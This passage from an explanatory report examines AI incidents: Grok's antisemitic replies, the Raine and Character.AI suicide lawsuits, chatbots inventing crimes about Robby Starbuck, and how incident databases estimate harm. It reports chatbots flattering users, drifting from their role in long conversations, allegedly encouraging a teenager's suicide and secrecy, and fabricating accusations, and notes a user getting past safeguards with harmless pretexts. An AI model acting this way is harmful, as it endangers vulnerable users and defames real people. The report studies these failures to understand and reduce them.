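It is also unclear how closely xAI was supervising Grok during the 16 hours the faulty update was active. xAI said it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. If it meant morning in California, the update stayed active for at least three hours after that.

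### Instruction fault or training fault

An engineer could test whether the restored instructions contributed to the antisemitic replies by running the model that was live on 8 July on the same threads, with and without those instructions. If the replies appeared only with the instructions, the instructions were a necessary part of the cause. xAI says it ran such experiments, but its explanation gives no figures for how often the replies appeared in each case.

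A second test would be to give the same instructions and threads to other companies' models. If those models mostly refused, Grok's training must have left it more likely to comply. Outsiders can't do this properly because X deleted many of the posts and xAI hasn't released the full text the model received. They would also need to know which version of the model was running, and whether the improvement Musk announced on 4 July included any retraining. He had promised to retrain Grok because it had learned from "far too much garbage".

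Both explanations are probably partly right. An instruction to match the tone of a thread doesn't contain the phrase "every damn time" or its antisemitic meaning, so the model must have picked these up from the thread or from its training text. Mei and colleagues note that xAI gave Grok data from X both in training and in use. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged the model to reproduce toxic material it had already absorbed. A model trained more firmly against hate speech might not have followed the same three lines of instructions.

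There is outside evidence that Grok copied users' tone at other times. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. A toxicity filter flagged 366 of Grok's replies, about 0.09%. Three people read the flagged replies and found that users had commonly either asked Grok to play a character or sworn at it and got the same language back. In one case, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then abused Grok with a racial slur. Grok gave a correct explanation full of profanity.

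The filter flagged no attacks on anyone's identity in the dataset, even though it includes 8 July. The sample for that month has only around 150 conversations every six hours, so about 400 would have come from the 16 hours. X had probably deleted some of the worst posts before the researchers could collect them, and a filter could easily miss a coded remark about a surname. The study therefore supports xAI's description of the mechanism but can't show how often that mechanism produced hateful posts that day.

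### Microsoft's Tay, nine years earlier

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter (now X). Within 24 hours, users had baited it into posting racist and antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft took it down and apologised.

Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from its conversations, so one group's abuse could affect what it later posted to other people. Users could also tell it to repeat a sentence. Grok's parameters didn't change while it was replying. A hostile thread influenced the replies in that thread, and xAI could fix Grok's instructions for everyone at once.

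Over time, Grok's output can affect later versions, because it becomes part of the web that they read. On 15 July, xAI explained why its new model, Grok 4, had been giving its surname as MechaHitler. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the previous week's events (Willison, 2025). The restored instructions did not cause this. xAI responded by changing Grok 4's instructions.

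### Removals, a court order and later outbursts

X removed posts by Grok on 8 July after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, according to Reuters' *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints* (2025). xAI stopped Grok's text replies that afternoon, and later its images. In its apology, xAI said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system, and promised to publish the new instructions. Linda Yaccarino resigned as X's chief executive on 9 July without giving a reason, so any connection to the posts is speculation.

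A Turkish court ordered the authorities to block access to Grok and have 50 posts taken down. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act. In the United States, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, cancelled a contract that would have given its employees access to Grok. However, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million the same month, and federal agencies can now use Grok for unclassified work under a later agreement.

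Changing the instructions didn't end the problem. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. The same month, Grok began ranking Musk above famous athletes and scientists, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", much as he had blamed manipulation in July. The Nazi imagery that Bouchaud collected at the end of December was produced differently, by Grok's image tools during the image-editing incident.

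### Who the databases hold responsible

AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X* (2025) lists xAI as the developer and "xAI and Grok" as the deployers. The company is easy to identify here, unlike in the robocall entry, which has two "Unknown" fields. Grok is a product, so it can't be responsible for deploying itself. The entry omits the neo-Nazi accounts, which would count as deployers under the database's current guide.

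X published all of these posts, and xAI had owned X since March 2025. The entry has no field for a publisher and lists X with Grok among the AI systems involved, so those fields don't show that Grok's developer also owned the site and could delete the posts.

The machine-assigned MIT labels give the main cause as "AI" and the outcome as "unintentional". "Unintentional" is reasonable for xAI, but not for the users who asked for a second Holocaust. "AI" is harder to defend because xAI traced the posts to three lines of instructions, and a coder who accepted that explanation would have chosen "human". Anyone who uses that label to count harm caused by people's decisions will miss this case.

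## Harm that no user intended: conversations about suicide and invented accusations

Some of the people who got hateful replies from Grok had been trying to get them, but in the next two cases nobody set out to hurt anyone else. A 16-year-old talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before his death, and Google's chatbots accused a political activist of made-up crimes. The boy's parents and the activist have both sued.

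(In the United States and Canada, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988. In Britain and Ireland, Samaritans answer on 116 123.)

| Field | *Raine v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI, which built and ran ChatGPT | Google, which built and ran Bard, Gemini and Gemma |
| Target | Adam Raine, the user | Robby Starbuck, an American activist |
| Output | Replies that allegedly encouraged suicide and secrecy | False accusations of sexual assault and other crimes |
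| Production route | Drift over a long conversation | Error |
| Spread | Private | Unknown; at least two people allegedly asked Starbuck about the claims |
| How it came to light | His parents read the conversations after his death | Starbuck learned of the first false statements in 2023 |
| Attribution | Certain for the tool; disputed for the cause of death | Good for the tool; undecided for legal fault |

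### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within months he was telling it he feared he had a mental illness, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. He died on 11 April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

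The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, explained how to hide evidence of an earlier attempt, and offered to draft a suicide note (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025)). When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it.

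The family's lawyers say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nobody stepped in. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they also argue OpenAI already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If the count is right, the flags are probably the most damaging evidence, because OpenAI's software had detected the danger while its chatbot continued the conversation. The lawyers also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the total would include any reply that gave him a suicide hotline number.

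In October 2025 the family filed a second version, *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, which accuses OpenAI of deliberately relaxing its rules. OpenAI's earlier guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. The family alleges that the newer ones required it to keep the conversation going and let the user feel heard. There is a clinical argument for the newer approach, because someone who gets a flat refusal may stop confiding in anyone, but it leaves much more to the model's judgement.

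### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said Adam had shown signs of serious risk, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It argued he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited getting around safety measures. He had sometimes got around them by giving harmless reasons for his questions. OpenAI also said the family had quoted the conversations selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

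The point about earlier risk is serious. The terms of use are a weaker defence, because OpenAI knew that many teenagers used ChatGPT and a boy in crisis is unlikely to be thinking about a contract. The 100 referrals can support either side, since they show that the safeguards worked some of the time but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a crisis and then continued the conversation.

The case does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, and lawyers have kept filing similar cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

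### How safeguards could fail over months of conversation

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

A chatbot continues whatever text it receives, as Grok did with hostile threads. After hundreds of messages, most of that text is the conversation itself, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. Any safety training that used mainly short exchanges may then have less influence. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was on average 39% lower when the tasks came in pieces. The experiment used tasks such as writing code, so it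 shows that long exchanges degrade models' performance in general, but it did not test safety.

Better evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied three open-weight models. They found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its trained role as a helpful assistant. The models stayed in that role in simulated conversations about coding, but tended to drift out of it when a simulated user talked about emotional troubles. The further they had drifted, the more likely they were to give harmful replies. Limiting the drift directly roughly halved harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them. Because the researchers intervened instead of just observing, this is fairly good evidence that drift is a cause of harmful replies. But they did not test GPT-4o, which Adam used, or study conversations with real people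 in distress.

In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group working with Stanford psychiatrists, tested ChatGPT and three competitors by posing as troubled teenagers. The chatbots handled single, explicit statements reasonably well but did much worse in long conversations where the warning signs were scattered.

The second suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain they were right and less willing to reconcile, yet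 they trusted that model more. The participants weren't suicidal, so it's unknown how far these results apply to someone convinced that life is hopeless.

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew later that month because it flattered users too much. Commentators often connect that version with this case despite the timing.

The Raines also blame ChatGPT's memory, which stored personal details and used them in later conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without that data. Stored profiles of the user increased excessive agreement the most, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but the result suggests that memory can make chatbots agree too readily.

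Evidence on companionship is more mixed. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. A Harvard team found that when users of companion apps said goodbye, more than a third of the apps' replies used guilt or a similar tactic to keep them talking. Such tactics worked in experiments, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT used them on Adam.

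### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert a parent if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before replying. It later added software that estimates a user's age and, in February 2026, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI also retrained its newer model, GPT-5. OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable replies in a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%, and that reliability in long conversations was above 95%. The company used its own tests and grading standards. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 9% failure rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. Even a fairly reliable system has many chances to fail someone who sends hundreds of messages.

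The Raines want a court to order more, including an automatic end to any conversation about suicide methods. That would have stopped the replies they describe, but it might also cut a person off when they most need help. For this reason, some clinicians prefer a chatbot that refuses to give dangerous information but continues the conversation and helps the user reach someone.

### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

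Adam came to confide in ChatGPT gradually, whereas Character.AI offered companionship from the start, with chatbots that play fictional characters, friends or partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of emotional and sexual conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

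Other families also sued, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with families in four states, including Garcia's. They did not disclose the terms. Because the cases ended without a trial, no jury decided whether a chatbot had contributed to a death.

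Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. The company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hopes to find a buyer and will otherwise shut the platform down. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links the filing to the families' lawsuits, but these were only part of the cause. The company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it short of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company was losing a great deal of money even after it had made its product worse to save some. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, so families who have not settled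 may have to compete with its other creditors for payment.

### Contribution or coincidence

Suicide rarely has one cause. The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* describes several strains in Adam's last months. He had lost his place on the basketball team, and a worsening bowel condition had led him to switch to online schooling. These strains could have put him at risk without ChatGPT, but they could also have left him with fewer people to talk to, which would have made a chatbot's replies matter more.

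California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which needn't mean the only cause, so the Raines could win even if a jury accepted everything OpenAI says about earlier risk.

Chatbots also help people. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but those accounts deserve as much weight as accounts from harmed users. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers, symptoms fell by an average of 51% among participants with depression, considerably more than in the control group. Clinicians designed Therabot and staff monitored its conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

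The complete conversation, with timestamps, is the most useful evidence about a single death. An investigator could look for points where a reply changed what the person did next. If Adam had been about to let his family know and dropped the idea after ChatGPT's reply, that would be much stronger evidence than ChatGPT agreeing with something he already believed. Engineers could also replay the conversation to see whether a safer model would have answered differently, but this can't show what Adam would have done if he had received a different answer.

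Individual cases can't establish whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Chatbots have so many users, some already suicidal, that some would die by suicide even if the conversations had no effect. Researchers would need to compare people who have long emotional conversations with chatbots to otherwise similar people who don't. If the first group's risk is R times the second's, and the groups really are comparable, the share of deaths in the first group that would not otherwise have occurred is:

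(R − 1) ÷ R

That share is a third if the risk is 1.5 times as high, and half if it doubles. It is hard to make the groups comparable, because people may turn to a chatbot precisely when they are getting worse. Companies could avoid this problem by giving a new safeguard to a random half of their users first and comparing the outcomes of the two halves. Deaths are so rare that only an enormous trial could detect a difference in them, so researchers would probably have to measure emergency treatment or reported suicide attempts among users who agreed to take part.

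### The accusations against Robby Starbuck

Starbuck's case has no such uncertainty about what is true. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a notorious white supremacist. He complained publicly to Google, and an employee contacted him the same day. Two months later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and he sued in October. In Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams lists the 22 outputs at issue, which date from 14 August to 17 October. They include accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for violating a restraining order, a shooting, and abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Four put him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of this is true. According to PPC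 Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Google's spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had "addressed in 2023". But all 22 outputs came almost two years later.

It is much less clear who saw these statements. Starbuck says a Google chatbot told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots don't normally have access to such records, so the number is very likely another invention. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the chatbot on this point while claiming that it routinely produces falsehoods. The judge accepted the figure because at this stage of the case she had to assume that Starbuck's factual claims were true. Better evidence comes from two people who allegedly approached him in 2025, one to ask about the assault claims and the other believing he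 had been at the riot.

### How a model invents a crime

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination partly to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right therefore expects p points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when:

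p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

A model's guesses are most often wrong about facts that appear rarely in its training text, such as details of a minor public figure's life. That text includes many articles about controversial activists, which often mention allegations and court cases. When someone asks what Starbuck has been accused of, the model is therefore likely to produce an accusation, whether or not anyone has made one. If the person then asks for sources, the model can invent those in the same way, as Starbuck alleges happened.

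Search summaries can also go wrong by combining real pages. In a case decided by LG München I (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, described a Munich publisher as known for subscription scams. The overview cited a law firm's warning that concerned another business and never mentioned the publisher. The search was leading, since Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the company's name, and the overview began with "Yes".

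### Claims for lost business

Starbuck is seeking $15 million but has not described losing a job or contract. Judge Adams let the claim proceed because Starbuck describes emotional distress, including fear that someone will attack his family over things he didn't do.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), saying that AI Overviews had falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The attorney general had sued several solar lenders in 2024, so Google's software may have attached a real case to the wrong company. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 and cited what Google had shown, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

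The company's total is harder to accept. It put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and less than three months later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. To recover that much, it will have to show how many customers left because of the overview rather than prices, interest rates or a competitor. A federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline, so that ruling didn't address the merits.

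### Fault when no human wrote the words

American law requires public figures like Starbuck to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A model has no knowledge in the legal sense, and under existing precedent a company acts with actual malice only if the particular people responsible for the publication did. The dispute is therefore about what Google's staff knew and what they did about it.

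The two letters from Starbuck's lawyers are therefore important. Google objected that he had not disclosed their contents and that they went to its legal department rather than its engineers. Judge Adams replied that the letters might have described the same false claims and might have reached the right people, and on 24 July 2026 she refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a claim in Delaware need only be possible, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. The law professor Eugene Volokh discusses these "unusually permissive" rules in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Google had also agreed, for this motion only, to assume that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling gives Starbuck access to Google's internal evidence but is little indication of whether he will win.

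OpenAI won a similar case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the output was probably false. Judge Adams treated that case as different because the Georgia judge had decided it after the parties had exchanged evidence, and because Walters had not warned OpenAI beforehand.

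If warnings create liability, companies will need a way to act on them. They can't simply delete one false sentence from a model, but they can filter its output. OpenAI has at times stopped ChatGPT from producing certain names, including the name of an Australian mayor whom the chatbot had falsely described as a convicted criminal. This works, but it also blocks true information and affects everyone with the same name.

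If the courts treat Wolf River as a private party, as Volokh expects, it would generally have to prove only negligence. A jury could find that Google was careless to publish the overview without checking it against the pages it cited.

The Munich court didn't need to find Google at fault, because German law lets someone stop an unlawful statement even if the speaker was blameless. Google argued that it was only presenting other people's information, and that users know they should check AI answers. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement, since it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. They were also concerned that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the people who wrote the linked pages had never made the accusation.

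Their order of 28 May 2026 came roughly four months after the searches and carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Because it is an interim injunction, it awards no compensation, for which German law does generally require fault. Google intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes similar reasoning by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the question in the Hamm case.

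## What the number of recorded incidents says about how often harm occurs

The Raine and Starbuck cases are public because somebody sued. Most chatbot conversations stay private, as do many fake nudes and cloned voices. The incident databases keep growing, but their totals can rise even when AI is no more harmful than before.

### Three quantities in one count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes up how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often that use causes harm. Roughly:

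recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, such as conversations held or images made. Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot, one in 10,000 does harm, and one harm in 50 reaches a database. That produces 100 harms and two records. If exposure then doubles and journalists become twice as likely to report a case, the database gains eight records instead of two, even though each conversation is as risky as before.

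Press attention can raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but that individual failures may get less coverage once AI becomes routine.

Year-to-year comparisons can also put a good deal of harm in the wrong year, because incidents are not always listed under the date the harm began. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries in that database between February and April 2026, but some of the events were older. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date under which a database lists an incident with the date the harm began, where they knew both. The median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of the incidents it was at least 485 days.

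### A question with four fixed parts

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology, where researchers also have to work with patchy reports and populations of unknown size. They begin by fixing a question with four parts, which they call SORT. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm in the United States:

- **Subject:** conversations between American users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
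- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 compared with 2025

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. The analyst estimates exposure and harm separately for both years, using the best evidence available, which is ranked in tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. In Tier 2 the analyst combines partial sources, and in Tier 3 experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains (Tier 4). The final answer is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two estimates.

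Harm per exposure is the harm divided by the exposure, so its trend follows from the other two:

change in harm per exposure = (harm in year 2 ÷ harm in year 1) ÷ (exposure in year 2 ÷ exposure in year 1)

If harm doubles while exposure triples, harm per exposure falls by a third. The two trends place each question in one of four categories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
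|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the smaller group still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue whatever seems to be working |

A question is unclassifiable if the evidence can't establish both directions. The labels also don't show how much harm there is, and total harm can still be growing when the label is "mitigating".

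### Two records, then twelve

For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harmful conversations each matching entry covered. It found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

Two of the twelve entries for 2025 supply nearly the whole total, so the increase does not mean that chatbots became thousands of times more harmful in a year. Both are composite records, which describe a general problem instead of an event. One concerned chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other concerned an OpenAI estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent. Of the remaining ten entries, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of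 safety tests, and one was another composite record.

That estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that is over a million people a week, as Dataconomy (2025) reported. But the figure counts people who may have been in danger, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Many may have received a good answer, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT produced harmful output.

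This undermines Mengesha and colleagues' attempt to use the databases to set a lower bound on the true harm. A lower bound has to consist of known cases, and most of the 10,014 are a language model's guess about two general articles. Their published procedure is also not to infer a trend if either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. They nevertheless describe the database counts as consistent in direction with their other estimates.

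Counting only the individual cases gives two for 2024 and six for 2025. Cleaning the OECD monitor's data in the same way for both years left one case from 2024 and three from 2025. Both databases show a threefold rise, but the numbers are so small that a single lawsuit could change that result.

### From ten records to millions of conversations

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated exposure without using the databases. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were American, and used web traffic to scale up the result to include other chatbots. That gave about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to every week of both years.

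Estimating the harm required knowing the share of replies that went wrong. Based on OpenAI's tests of successive models, this share was put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
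| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the trajectory counts as "mitigating", even though the estimated number of harmful conversations was 1.6 million higher in 2025 than in 2024.

The result is very uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, though both factors are rough guesses. They drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw, with an extra penalty for doubt about the direction of a trend. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. Under the same assumptions, the 95% range for the change in harm per exposure runs from a fall of about 82% to a rise of about 73%.

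A more basic problem is that the 60% comes from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI, which ran them, warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", but Mengesha and colleagues applied them to ordinary conversations. A reply could also fail OpenAI's tests without encouraging suicide, because the standard for an acceptable reply is stricter than that. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high, and they are not reliable counts of people whom a chatbot encouraged to harm themselves.

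The trend is more reliable than the totals. The harm figures are the exposure figures multiplied by a failure rate, so dividing one by the other cancels most errors in the number of users. The trend then depends mainly on whether ChatGPT's failure rate fell in real use as it did in the tests. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in practice after its updates, which is close to the assumed 60% drop, from 20% to 8%. But OpenAI was assessing its own product under its own definitions, and the clinicians it had grade replies on mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

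The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI says small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot, because the conversations are so rare and its detection software raises some false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%.

All of this also assumes that ChatGPT is typical of chatbots. By May 2026 Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Companion apps have far fewer users, but many are teenagers, and most of the well-known deaths involve teenagers. The rate of harm among teenagers could be rising even if the average across all users is falling.

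### When the honest answer is to abstain

The same method works better when a government requires reports. American companies must report certain crashes of self-driving cars, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

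Mengesha and colleagues abstained on deepfake investment scams. They found 13 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 21 for 2025, and the language model's estimate of victims for 2025 ranged from 23 to 970,166. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about half, but older surveys suggest that only about one fraud victim in 20 complains to an official or consumer body. Exposure is even harder to estimate because it includes failed attempts, which scammers don't publish. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, but they don't present this as a finding.

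A chatbot company can count its conversations, but nobody can count the images that people make with a downloaded model on their own computers. This limit matters a great deal because most of the content in the cases so far involves somebody who meant harm.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to get around this by measuring exposure to deepfakes by the number of "stars", or bookmarks, that eight popular deepfake projects had received on GitHub, giving older stars less weight. Stars track programmers' interest in the tools, which may have little to do with how many fakes people make. The count would miss anyone who used an undressing app or asked Grok to make a fake. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models of this kind can't determine risk on their own and should instead inform a panel of experts.

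### Missing incidents and double counting

Companies' reports to investors look like a possible independent check on the news-based databases. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, from the following 12 months.

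Companies identified only four of the 307 incidents in their filings. They mentioned three more only through a related lawsuit or investigation, bringing the total to at most seven. For another 278, the company wrote about the same general type of technology or harm but did not mention the incident. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in the filings, nor did any of the 57 involving generative AI errors.

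Companies must tell investors about matters that are important to the business, and a chatbot's false statement about one person rarely is, so the companies weren't necessarily hiding anything. The incidents that did appear mostly involved large costs or legal proceedings, such as the $304 million that the property company Zillow lost on closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business. In their larger set of 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues similarly found that companies had reported 33 themselves.

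Neither study can show how many incidents the databases miss, because both started from incidents the databases already had. They do show that company filings are nearly useless as a second source. Deliberate misuse is especially hard to trace through filings. It makes up 43% of Allmendinger's full set of 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those that could be matched to a company's filings.

Combined databases also count some events more than once. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, and represented each entry by one news article. They did not remove duplicates across the three, so their 9,705 articles cover fewer than 9,705 incidents, and a widely reported case can count three times in their percentages.

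Many incidents are probably recorded more than once. The AI Incident Database had 1,597 records in late July 2026, and AIAAIC has more than 2,200. Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates across the two and got 2,872 incidents, more than 900 fewer than the combined total. They also left out anything before 2016, so duplicates don't explain the whole difference, but they probably explain much of it.

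Overlap can be useful if the lists are independent. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. With two lists of incidents, the estimate would be:

total incidents ≈ (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number on both

The incident databases draw on much the same news stories, so a case recorded in one is more likely to be recorded in the other. This makes the overlap between them too large and the estimate of total incidents too low. Hotline reports and court records would make a better second list.

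### Which harms get recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it is recorded in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and keep a record of it. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to include the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Each filter removes some of the remaining cases, so if nine in ten pass each one, just over half end up in the database. If only half pass each one, fewer than one in 60 do.

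Incidents are most likely to be recorded when they are sudden and shocking, happen in English, and have a victim who speaks out. One outrageous reply from a chatbot used in America may be in the news within hours. If pupils share a fake nude at a school where people speak a language that few international outlets cover, nobody outside the school may ever hear about it.

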